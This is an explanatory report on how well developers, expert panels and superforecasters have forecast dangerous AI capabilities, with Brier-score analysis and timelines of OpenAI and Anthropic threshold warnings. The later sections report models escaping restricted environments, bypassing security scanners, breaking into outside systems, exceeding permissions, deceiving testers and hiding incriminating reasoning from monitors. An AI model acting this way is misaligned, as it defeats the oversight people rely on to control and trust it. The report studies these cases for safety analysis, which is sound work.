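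The most explicit attempt in the same survey to forecast from unfinished runs is a 2023 study of memorisation, which tried to predict which passages of its training data a finished model could repeat. The researchers argued that forecasters should above all avoid missed warnings, because missing a passage means training a full model that leaks it, while a false alarm wastes only the small amount of compute used in a trial run.

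Barez and colleagues also forecast reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to earn rewards without giving users better answers. They used signals from the training process, such as falling diversity in the model's outputs. Given one case that led to reward hacking and one that didn't, their forecast would rank the first as riskier 82% of the time. That is accurate enough to choose which runs to examine, but probably not to stop a run automatically.

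The results of one training run may not reliably predict those of the next, even with the same design. When researchers repeat training from different random starting points, abilities generally appear at similar stages, but a few runs differ substantially. A frontier developer is unlikely to repeat its largest run to check whether it was an exception.

### Signals inside the model

Researchers have also looked for internal changes that come before changes in behaviour. The clearest example is a small model that learns arithmetic in which numbers wrap around, as on a clock. It soon gets the training problems right but does no better than chance on new ones. After a long delay, its score on new problems rises sharply. Researchers found that the model was gradually building a general method during the delay, so measuring that method's growth would have given early warning of the rise.

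This kind of training differs greatly from that of a large language model, but Barez and colleagues describe similar cases in language models. In one, attention patterns that follow sentence structure formed before the model improved on a grammar test. In another, the parts of the model that recall facts formed while its factual knowledge was barely improving.

Nearly all of this evidence is retrospective. The researchers studied the finished model, worked out which internal structure produced the ability, and then looked for that structure in saved checkpoints. They knew what to look for because the ability had already appeared. A fair test would use a signal found in one model to predict when the next model will gain the ability, and would also count false alarms.

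### Abilities without a test

All these methods require someone to specify the danger in advance, so none of them can forecast an ability that nobody has thought to test. Fine-tuning requires examples of the task, and forecasts of rare behaviour require a way to recognise that behaviour in an answer. The curves for reinforcement learning require problems with checkable solutions, and internal signals require some knowledge of how the ability works.

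Barez and colleagues describe a method called POLCA that is a step towards a more open search. It groups training examples whose losses fall in a similar pattern, and has found concepts that a model learned abruptly without any visible change in the overall loss. A developer could use it to notice that a model has suddenly learned something nobody was tracking. Researchers would still have to read the examples, work out what they have in common and design a test for whether the new ability is dangerous.

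## Forecasts by experts and forecasting panels

A developer that has no test for a danger can still ask people how likely it is. Several groups have asked panels of experts and experienced forecasters questions about AI, and some of the outcomes are now known. Panels have mostly underestimated how quickly models would improve on tests, but they greatly overestimated how much AI models would help novices in a laboratory experiment.

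### How a panel works

Panels often combine subject experts with superforecasters, people who did unusually well in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. The Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days away. The forum post *Where Would Good Forecasts Most Help AI Governance Efforts?* argues for scepticism about how far this skill extends to the AI questions that matter most for decisions.

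Much of the evidence comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts. The institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* describes its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), made up of more than 330 computer scientists, industry experts, economists and policy specialists, along with 60 superforecasters.

Each forecasting question needs a rule for deciding its answer, and a narrow rule can exclude an event that seems to fit. LEAP's organisers asked when the US, UK or EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. In June 2026, shortly after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the suspension did not count because Anthropic had already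 released the models.

A common way to score probabilities is the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the probability the forecaster gave, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. For example, a forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 by answering 70% and 0.25 by answering 90%.

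Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. Suppose three people forecast the same 20 events. Eight of the first ten happen, and two of the last ten do.

| Forecaster | First ten events | Last ten events | Calibrated? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% each | 20% each | Yes | 0.16 |
| Ben | 50% each | 50% each | Yes | 0.25 |
| Cem | 95% each | 5% each | No, overconfident | 0.18 |

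Ben is perfectly calibrated, but his forecasts are useless for deciding which events to prepare for. Cem's are more useful despite his overconfidence.

Checking a forecaster's calibration takes many resolved questions. If events that a forecaster rates at 70% happen 60% of the time, about 100 of them would have to resolve to distinguish the difference from chance. In most studies of AI forecasts, only a handful of questions have resolved, so the studies can show that particular forecasts were wrong but not whether the forecasters are calibrated.

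### Mathematics and general knowledge

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley started a contest to predict the best AI scores on four benchmarks each June from 2022 to 2025. Professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind competed for $5,000 per benchmark. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reported the first results. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the best score at the start was 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, and the result was 50.3%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge, they expected 57.1% and the result was about 68%.

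Both results fell in the far tails of the forecasters' distributions, so the forecasters had also been much too confident. Progress was somewhat faster than forecast on a video benchmark too, but slower on a benchmark that tests whether models can recognise images altered to cause errors.

The record MATH score came out on the day the forecast resolved. A day earlier, the best score was about 7%, so the forecast would have been too high. The size of the miss was therefore partly an accident of timing, but the forecasters had still given almost no probability to a jump that large.

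Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group he chose for its good track record. Samotsvety gave roughly a 25% chance that the best MATH score would exceed 50.3% by 2026, and models reached that level four years before then. Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution its users could enter, which may help explain why their MMLU forecast missed, but Samotsvety used a tool without that limit.

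Some forecasters did better the following year. In *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023), the MATH result of 69.6% fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's own forecast, and the MMLU result at the 66th. Metaculus, a website that combines many users' forecasts, did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters badly underestimated the MMLU result again. Steinhardt had warned that their median of 72.5% was below the 74.2% he expected from combining two existing models' strengths.

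A larger tournament in 2022 brought together 169 experts and superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to resolve. The table shows the probabilities that each group gave to four AI results that later occurred.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
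|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The same participants overestimated progress in carbon capture. For 2024, the median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Experts predicted more progress than superforecasters in both AI and carbon capture, so they were more accurate on AI but less accurate on carbon capture.

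Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which suits such rules. The group's median forecast was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

### Virology questions and laboratory work

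The forecast closest to a company's capability threshold concerned virology. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated when a model would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The test's questions are about what went wrong in a laboratory experiment, or what to do next. Most participants expected a model to match that team after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had matched it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

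The forecasters were off by more than five years, partly because they misjudged what existing models could already do. SecureBio, which built the test, reports in *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* that virologists averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their own expertise, while o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test. Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, had already beaten the median virologist. Matching the best team is harder than beating the median virologist, but testing the models available at the time would have shown the forecasters how close those models were.

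Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, describe forecasts that erred in the opposite direction. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use AI models from summer 2025, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed. Before the results were in, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted how many novices would complete all three core tasks.

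| | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

If the groups were about equal in size, five people succeeded without AI and four with it. With so few successes, the true success rate with AI could be as high as about 13%, which is still less than half the median forecast.

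Both studies concern the fear that AI could help someone make a biological weapon. Forecasters greatly underestimated how well models would answer questions about laboratory work, then overestimated how much that ability would help a novice do the work. The second result shows why it would be a mistake for a government to move every expert forecast of biological danger several years earlier based on the first study alone.

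### Forecasts by people who expected fast progress

People who expect rapid progress have forecast benchmark results more accurately. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores forecasts from a survey of 421 people, recruited mainly through the newsletter and X posts of the website AI Digest. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. The table gives their median forecasts for the end of 2025.

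| Benchmark | Skill | Score when the survey opened | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | AI research engineering | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity challenges | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The FrontierMath forecast is less remarkable than it looks, because o3's results soon raised the starting score to 24%. The largest error was on Cybench, the test closest to a dangerous capability, where even Pimpale and colleagues' high forecast had been too low.

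The respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its risk ratings during 2025. Their median estimates were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The medians have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, although three questions are far too few to judge forecasting skill. A fourth question, on persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI dropped the category.

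The best-known forecast that predicted faster progress than occurred is *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of AI progress from 2025 to 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), a self-assessment by the AI Futures Project, found that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures was roughly 65% as fast as predicted. At that rate, a year of progress in the scenario takes about 18 months.

Part of the shortfall may come from poor measurement of how much AI speeds up programmers. In a discussion of the grading, the AI Futures Project said it had set its early-2025 estimate of this speedup too high because METR had not yet published a study in which AI tools slowed programmers down, and that this arguably made the grade too harsh. Despite the shortfall, the project's forecasts of when major milestones will arrive had moved slightly earlier by the time of *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026).

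*AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred, while the survey's median forecast for the same year was close or too slow on most benchmarks. Survey respondents who expected machines to outperform people by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

### The 2026 panel

LEAP's members, who come from a wider range of backgrounds, have again underestimated the speed of progress. In late 2025 they forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports a median expert forecast of 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% after the survey closed.

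The set had only 15 problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five of them, a score the median expert had expected five years later. A reader of the results noted that the four best earlier models had solved three between them, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the problems AI could already solve. The forecast was too low, but the jump in ability was smaller than the rise in the best single score suggests.

In April and May 2026, the panel forecast METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate, a stricter measure than the 50% horizon. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the longest such horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a horizon of 3.1 hours for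 Claude Mythos Preview.

The experts' forecast implies a doubling about every seven months. This matches METR's trend since 2019, but progress over the previous year had already been faster than that. Their longer forecast implies a sharp slowdown. The median expert gave a 50% chance that a model would reach eight hours by 2030. Going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight at the end of 2030 would mean a doubling time of more than three years.

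Individual forecasters who follow AI closely have had the same trouble. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a Planned Obsolescence blogger reports that their January forecast of the year's 50% time horizon already seemed clearly too conservative by early March.

### Testing the explanations

One explanation is that forecasters had too little history. When the MATH contest began, very few models had published results, and all of those results were poor. But forecasters could have looked at other new benchmarks. A reader of Steinhardt's post cited LAMBADA, a language test on which the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. A rise that fast would have justified a much wider forecast range for MATH. Lack of history is a weaker explanation for the time-horizon forecast, since METR's series covered seven years.

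Epoch AI found that several forecasters predicted Cybench scores from how hard the tasks seemed instead of extending the available trend in past scores. Others expected companies to avoid publishing results that made their models look dangerous. But extending a trend isn't always enough. Many respondents expected the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to grow two- to threefold in a year, and it grew almost fivefold.

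Saturation, where scores rise more slowly as they approach a benchmark's ceiling, can explain some forecasts that were too high, but not why panels have so often been too low. Forecasters expected the score on SWE-bench Verified to reach 88%, partly because scores on other benchmarks had risen quickly once they started climbing, but it reached only 81%. Epoch AI doubted that faulty problems were the reason, since it estimated that only 5% to 10% of them were faulty. OpenAI's audit found faults in about 16% of the full set, which makes faulty problems a more plausible explanation.

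A more serious problem is that forecasters tend to get questions that are easy to resolve, and these may not measure the danger. OpenAI's decision to raise its weapons rating settled one of the survey questions without anyone checking whether a novice could make a weapon. Epoch AI took the decision as evidence that respondents had underestimated how much models could help non-experts, yet Active Site's trial found no significant benefit from models released a few months earlier. Both could be right, because models improved and the tasks differed.

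Forecasting questions that ask about the danger directly are hard to write. *Where Would Good Forecasts Most Help AI Governance Efforts?* tries to turn OpenAI's 2023 "critical" threshold for such weapons into a question with a clear answer. One of the question's conditions is that a non-expert using the model can develop a known threat while a similar person without it cannot. Testing this condition would be too dangerous, as would the ideal test of Karnofsky's tripwire, so the question might never resolve.

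### Probabilities of harm

There is little reason to pay a panel to predict test scores if a trend line does it equally well. But panels can also estimate how likely real-world harm is, which scaling laws and benchmark trends do not. The median LEAP expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance. The experts also expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, nearly $21 billion in 2025, to reach $46 billion in 2031 if AI progressed slowly and $70 billion if it progressed rapidly.

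Panels can also estimate how much a safeguard would help before a model exists. In the Forecasting Research Institute's biosecurity study, the median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3% a year. The estimate rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but fell to 0.4% if companies also protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. That reduction of 0.85 percentage points means at least 850 fewer expected deaths a year, which a government could weigh against the cost of the safeguards.

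Such figures are much less certain than they look. Before Parry and colleagues' participants saw the trial results, their median estimate for a similar outbreak in 2028 was 0.3%, but the middle half of their answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. A safeguard that is clearly justified at 1% might not be at 0.005%. The range narrowed considerably after they learned the results and saw one another's forecasts, but closer agreement doesn't show that the forecasts were accurate.

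There is also no good way yet to tell whose estimates to trust. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their views on long-term risks. A good record of forecasting benchmark results therefore doesn't make someone's estimate of catastrophic risk more credible.

The virology forecasts give a rare chance to check a conditional estimate, which assumes that some other event has happened. Experts in the biosecurity study said the annual risk would rise from 0.3% to 1.5% if a model matched the best team of virologists. A model then did so, but when Parry and colleagues surveyed their forecasters months later, the median was still 0.3%. The comparison is imperfect because the people and the exact definitions differed. But it suggests that experts' answers about a hypothetical model may not match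 what experts believe once that model exists.

AI systems may make it cheaper to ask many more such questions. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) found that ten professional forecasters had only a tiny, statistically insignificant lead over a team of the ten best AI forecasters. But decisions about safeguards depend on conditional questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on those when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier.

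## Developers' warnings compared with what their models did

Developers are usually best placed to forecast what a new model can do, because they see its test results first. OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly warned that coming models might cross one of their capability thresholds. Warnings about the lower thresholds came one to five months before the companies applied the matching safeguards. OpenAI's warning about its highest cybersecurity level came only after it had built and tested the model.

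### OpenAI's biology warning

On 18 June 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that it expected upcoming models to reach its High level in biology, meaning they could meaningfully help a novice with basic relevant training to create a biological or chemical threat. It did not say when. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, expected some successors of its o3 model to reach High, according to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025).

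Twenty-nine days later, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, a model from the o3 family that can browse the web and use a computer. It was the first launch the company treated as High in biology. OpenAI has not said when it trained the model, but because the launch followed so soon, training was probably well advanced or finished when the company issued the warning. OpenAI also tests for dangerous capabilities during training, so it may already have seen early results.

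OpenAI had given an earlier warning in February, 142 days before the July launch of ChatGPT agent and possibly before it trained that model. Its *Deep Research System Card* (2025) said that OpenAI's models were "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats and that the company expected them to cross that threshold soon. The warning followed tests on a model built from an early version of o3.

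OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports mixed results. On 350 questions about virology experiments that had gone wrong, ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models, although all of them beat the average human score of 40%. On questions about faulty laboratory protocols, it did better than earlier models but worse than the median expert. It correctly answered four of ten very hard questions from SecureBio that required searching the scientific literature, while o3 averaged 1.5. Biosafety experts who tried the model thought it could save trained researchers days of work, but they also found errors that could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

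OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. It applied the High safeguards because earlier models were already close to the threshold, and several small improvements could together cross it even if none looked decisive. This is a sensible approach when capabilities improve gradually, but it means the launch did not show that the June forecast was correct.

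OpenAI had its safeguards against misuse ready at launch, after working on them for more than a year and running early versions on o3. One program checked all of the agent's traffic for biology, and a second model then judged whether an answer was dangerous. The first found 96% of biology-related content in testing, and the second caught about 84% of the dangerous material in a deliberately difficult set. The company's own security was less clear. The blog post *ChatGPT Agent* criticized OpenAI for not saying whether its security controls met its own High standard, and added that outsiders could not check such a claim anyway.

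OpenAI was ready because it had started preparing long before it warned the public. Outsiders who might have wanted to prepare, such as firms that screen DNA orders, had one to five months.

### Anthropic's decision to prepare anyway

When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it warned that future models might soon approach or cross its weapons threshold. A model crosses this threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic scientific education make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was far enough below the threshold to need only ordinary protections, but it had improved on some tasks related to biological weapons.

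After that release, Anthropic decided to apply stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), to its next most advanced model whether or not tests showed that the model needed them. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company wanted the protections in place before they might be required and expected to need practice to get them right.

That model, Claude Opus 4, came out in May. Anthropic may already have been training it when it gave the warning in February, but it based the warning on tests of the previous model. Opus 4 was clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some of the weapons-related tasks, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released alongside it, improved more modestly and did not approach the threshold. A trend drawn through earlier models could not have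 predicted this difference between the two.

Anthropic did not determine whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the company could not rule out that the model was risky, but did not claim to know that it was. Anthropic said it might remove the protections if further testing showed they were unnecessary.

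Three months was enough for Anthropic to finish work it had already begun. It had more than 100 security controls, as well as classifiers to block dangerous answers. Outside researchers had tested the classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet before the launch. But the classifiers initially covered only biological weapons, and the limits on how fast data could leave Anthropic's systems, which slow the theft of a large model, were still preliminary. The security measures mainly addressed skilled non-state attackers.

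Anthropic also announced that Opus 4 did not need protections at the next level up, ASL-4. But the forum post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* points out that the company had not publicly defined ASL-4, although it had promised to do so in its 2023 policy. A spokesperson replied that this policy was outdated.

### Cyber warnings before the first High launch

OpenAI began to warn about cyberattacks in November 2025. In the *GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max System Card*, it judged that model to be below the High threshold but expected its models to cross it soon. It repeated this warning in the *GPT‑5.2‑Codex System Card*, where it also judged the model to be below High.

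OpenAI said in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (10 December 2025) that it was planning as though each new model could reach its "High" level of cybersecurity capability. A model reaches that level if it can build working remote attacks on well-defended systems using previously unknown flaws, or meaningfully help with complex, stealthy intrusions.

OpenAI supported this with scores on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a contestant breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. Scores rose from 27% with GPT-5 in August to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. The odds of success rose more than eightfold, from about 0.37 to 3.2, and another such increase would bring the score to about 96%. The trend was a good reason to prepare, but the test would soon be too easy to measure how dangerous the next model was.

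OpenAI first treated a launch as High in cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, 57 days after the December warning and two to three months after the first warning in November. OpenAI may have been training the model by December, but it has not published the training dates. It again reported, in its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026), that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold but could not rule this out.

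The cyber safeguards were less mature than those for biology. In December OpenAI was still working out which abilities to restrict to vetted users. It had layered protections by February and strengthened them at each later launch. On a set of cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-5.6 Sol, a later High model, refused 59% of requests, compared with 91.5% for its successor, Astra. OpenAI also runs separate classifiers, so these figures don't measure its full defences, but they suggest that the models' own refusals had been a weak layer.

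### Astra and the Critical level

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI warned in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and internal tests from the previous few days. A model is at the Critical level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

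This warning came after the first tests. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess ‘critical’ hacking capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI had announced the previous Sunday that Astra had solved ten long-standing mathematics problems. The model was therefore already doing demanding work at least five days before the public warning. The August post mentions the 2025 biology warning as a precedent, but it does not mention any earlier warning that a model might reach Critical.

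OpenAI confirmed the Critical designation on 1 September, 25 days after the warning, and began releasing Astra two days later. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. Unlike the three earlier designations, this one rested on a finding that the model had met the threshold.

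Twenty-five days was enough to prepare the model for release with stronger refusals, monitoring of its actions and tight limits on who could use its most advanced cyber abilities. But it was not enough for the safeguards that OpenAI's rules require during development at the Critical level, which were unfinished when the company discovered that it might need them. On 7 August it was still introducing stricter isolation and better protection for the weights, and it paused Astra work that did not meet the new requirements. Eleven days later, a significant number of Astra tasks were still paused.

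OpenAI reacted quickly, but with a forecast made before training, it could have avoided rebuilding its research systems around a model that already existed. It had some basis for a forecast, because its models had gone from below High to High within the previous year and their scores were rising fast.

Astra did worse in outside tests than in one of OpenAI's own. In the company's simulation, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems instead of doing its assigned task in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. But in the UK AI Security Institute's simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised attacks through the software supply chain in 29.2% of attempts, compared with 6.3% for Sol, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. The institute tested without OpenAI's standard safeguards and cautioned that the model may sometimes have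 realised it was in a simulation. The two tests posed different tasks, so both results can be correct. A developer that ran only one of them could have misjudged whether the new model was safer.

### A large training run held back

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was on hold while it trained and tested at smaller scale. It wanted to see how the models behaved, check that its safeguards worked and gather more evidence of alignment before deciding whether to go ahead with the large run. It had already paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks.

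OpenAI imposed the hold because of both the July incident, in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, and the preliminary findings about Astra. It restarted the large run on 28 August, ten days after announcing the hold, but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September.

OpenAI used small runs much as forecasters recommend, except that it was mainly looking for unwanted behaviour, not estimating a capability. It also published much less than it had for GPT-4. It didn't say how large the smaller runs were, what result would have kept the large run on hold, or what the smaller runs found. It said it restarted the large run because new safety and security requirements were in place. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the small-scale results influenced the decision or OpenAI was only waiting for engineers to finish.

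OpenAI estimated that the newly required monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered. If the system detected a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff had to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

On 20 September, 23 days after the restart, an agent in a training run got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours more to stop the run. It then paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Small-scale checks and better monitoring did not prevent this failure in a frontier run, though it is not clear whether it was the run that OpenAI had restarted in August.

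### Failures that no test had covered

OpenAI had no test for some of the problems it met in 2026. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, which OpenAI published on 20 July 2026, describes a model trained to work alone for very long periods and then released to a limited group of staff. Earlier models usually stopped and reported back when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one case, it spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment to publish a result it had been told to share only inside the company. In another, it got past a security scanner while trying to obtain solutions that other systems had submitted privately.

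OpenAI's tests before internal use had missed this behaviour, partly because it had designed them for models that work over shorter periods. Each step could look acceptable by itself while the whole sequence broke the rules. The company paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures and added a monitor that follows the whole task. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the original situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access.

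OpenAI did not warn of this failure because it had not identified it in advance. It had restricted the release and set up enough monitoring to notice the problem, which kept the consequences small.

The Hugging Face incident, also in July, had worse consequences. According to Fortune (2026), it involved GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated, but not Astra. A serious real-world attack therefore involved a model that OpenAI had rated High, below its top threshold of Critical. OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the attack, but the agents were running inside a cyber test. The company had misjudged where in development the danger would arise and had concentrated its monitoring on internal use and large reinforcement-learning runs, which it considered riskier.

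A successor model can also behave worse than its predecessor, as GPT-6.1 Astra did. On 1 September, OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. It planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but shelved the release on 28 September. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the new version was more deceptive than its predecessor and tended to exceed its permissions. It was also less inclined to give up on difficult tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between making a model persistent and keeping it within its authority.

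The tests on GPT-6.1 Astra came in time to stop its release, but only after OpenAI had paid to train it. OpenAI's release plan suggests that it had expected the model to pass. The company's *Safety overview* (2026), published at Astra's launch, contained one sign of trouble. It reported that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to reveal incriminating information there.

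### Lead times compared

The table measures lead time from the public warning to the date on which the company applied or confirmed the higher level.

| Case | Warning | Lead time | Stage when the warning came | What the model showed | What was ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High in biology, 17 July 2025 | February and 18 June 2025 | 142 days and 29 days | February: possibly before training. June: probably late in training or after it | Mixed results and no definitive evidence | Misuse safeguards; security unclear |
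| Anthropic, ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | February 2025 | About 3 months | Before the reported tests, possibly during training | Clear gains; crossing neither confirmed nor ruled out | Classifiers and over 100 security controls, some preliminary |
| OpenAI, High in cyber, 5 February 2026 | November and 10 December 2025 | 2 to 3 months and 57 days | Unknown, possibly during training | Crossing not ruled out | Layered safeguards that later needed strengthening |
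| OpenAI, Critical in cyber, 1 September 2026 | 7 August 2026 | 25 days | After first tests | Threshold met | Release safeguards by September; development safeguards unfinished in August |
| OpenAI's long-running model, July 2026 | None known | None | Failures found in internal use | Repeatedly got around restrictions | Limited access and monitoring |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | None known | None | Problems found in tests before release | More deception and unauthorised action | OpenAI withheld the model |

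None of the warnings came early enough to begin the slowest security work. The earliest gave less than five months' notice, and it is uncertain whether any warning came before the company had started training the model it was about.

### Why these cases make a poor track record

The companies decide which warnings to publish. If OpenAI or Anthropic privately expected a model to cross a threshold and it fell well short, the public would probably never hear of the forecast. The public would probably also never learn that a crossing had surprised staff if the company preferred to say it had been preparing for it. Without a complete list of forecasts, nobody can calculate how often developers are right. Each company also decides whether its own model has crossed the threshold.

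The wording of the warnings makes them harder to compare with what the models did. "In the near future" has no end date, so readers can't tell when it has turned out to be wrong. "Cannot rule out" describes how much the company knows, so it isn't a forecast. If OpenAI had concluded in September that Astra was below Critical, its August statement would still have been true. If it had instead given a 70% chance that it would confirm the Critical level by 1 September, readers could have scored the forecast. The Brier score would have been 0.09, because OpenAI did confirm the level by then, compared with 0.49 if it had not.

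Precautionary designations are good policy, but they make false alarms hard to detect. NTI's *Risky Business* praises OpenAI for classifying ChatGPT agent as High without definitive evidence and recommends the approach to other developers. If a company applied safeguards to ten models, each with a 10% chance of being dangerous (the break-even point in the earlier example), it could expect nine of the designations to be wrong, yet the decision would still be sensible. But unless the company later checked which models had been below the threshold, all ten designations would look like successful warnings.

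In the Active Site trial, AI models from summer 2025 gave novices no significant benefit. This is some evidence that models of that generation had not reached the level OpenAI and Anthropic were guarding against, though the trial was small and the thresholds cover people with some scientific training. OpenAI kept its High label for biology. It used almost the same precautionary wording for GPT-5 in August 2025, and a year later it was still treating new versions of GPT-5.6 as High. By then the models had improved so much that the label may well have become correct, though no one outside the company could say when.

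## How regulators could use uncertain forecasts

Developers' public warnings are too few and too vague to show how good their forecasts are, and expert panels have both overestimated and underestimated capabilities. A regulator still has to decide what to require before the next large training run. A poor forecast may be good enough to justify some measures but not others, because some are far less burdensome.

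### When preparing is worth the cost

Let *C* be the cost of preparing, which someone pays whether or not the capability appears, and *L* the loss that preparation would avert if it does. If *p* is the probability that a model will reach the threshold, preparing early is worthwhile when:

*p* > *C* / *L*

This is a simpler form of the earlier break-even rule. If safeguards cost $50 million and would avert a $1 billion loss, the break-even probability of that loss is 5%.

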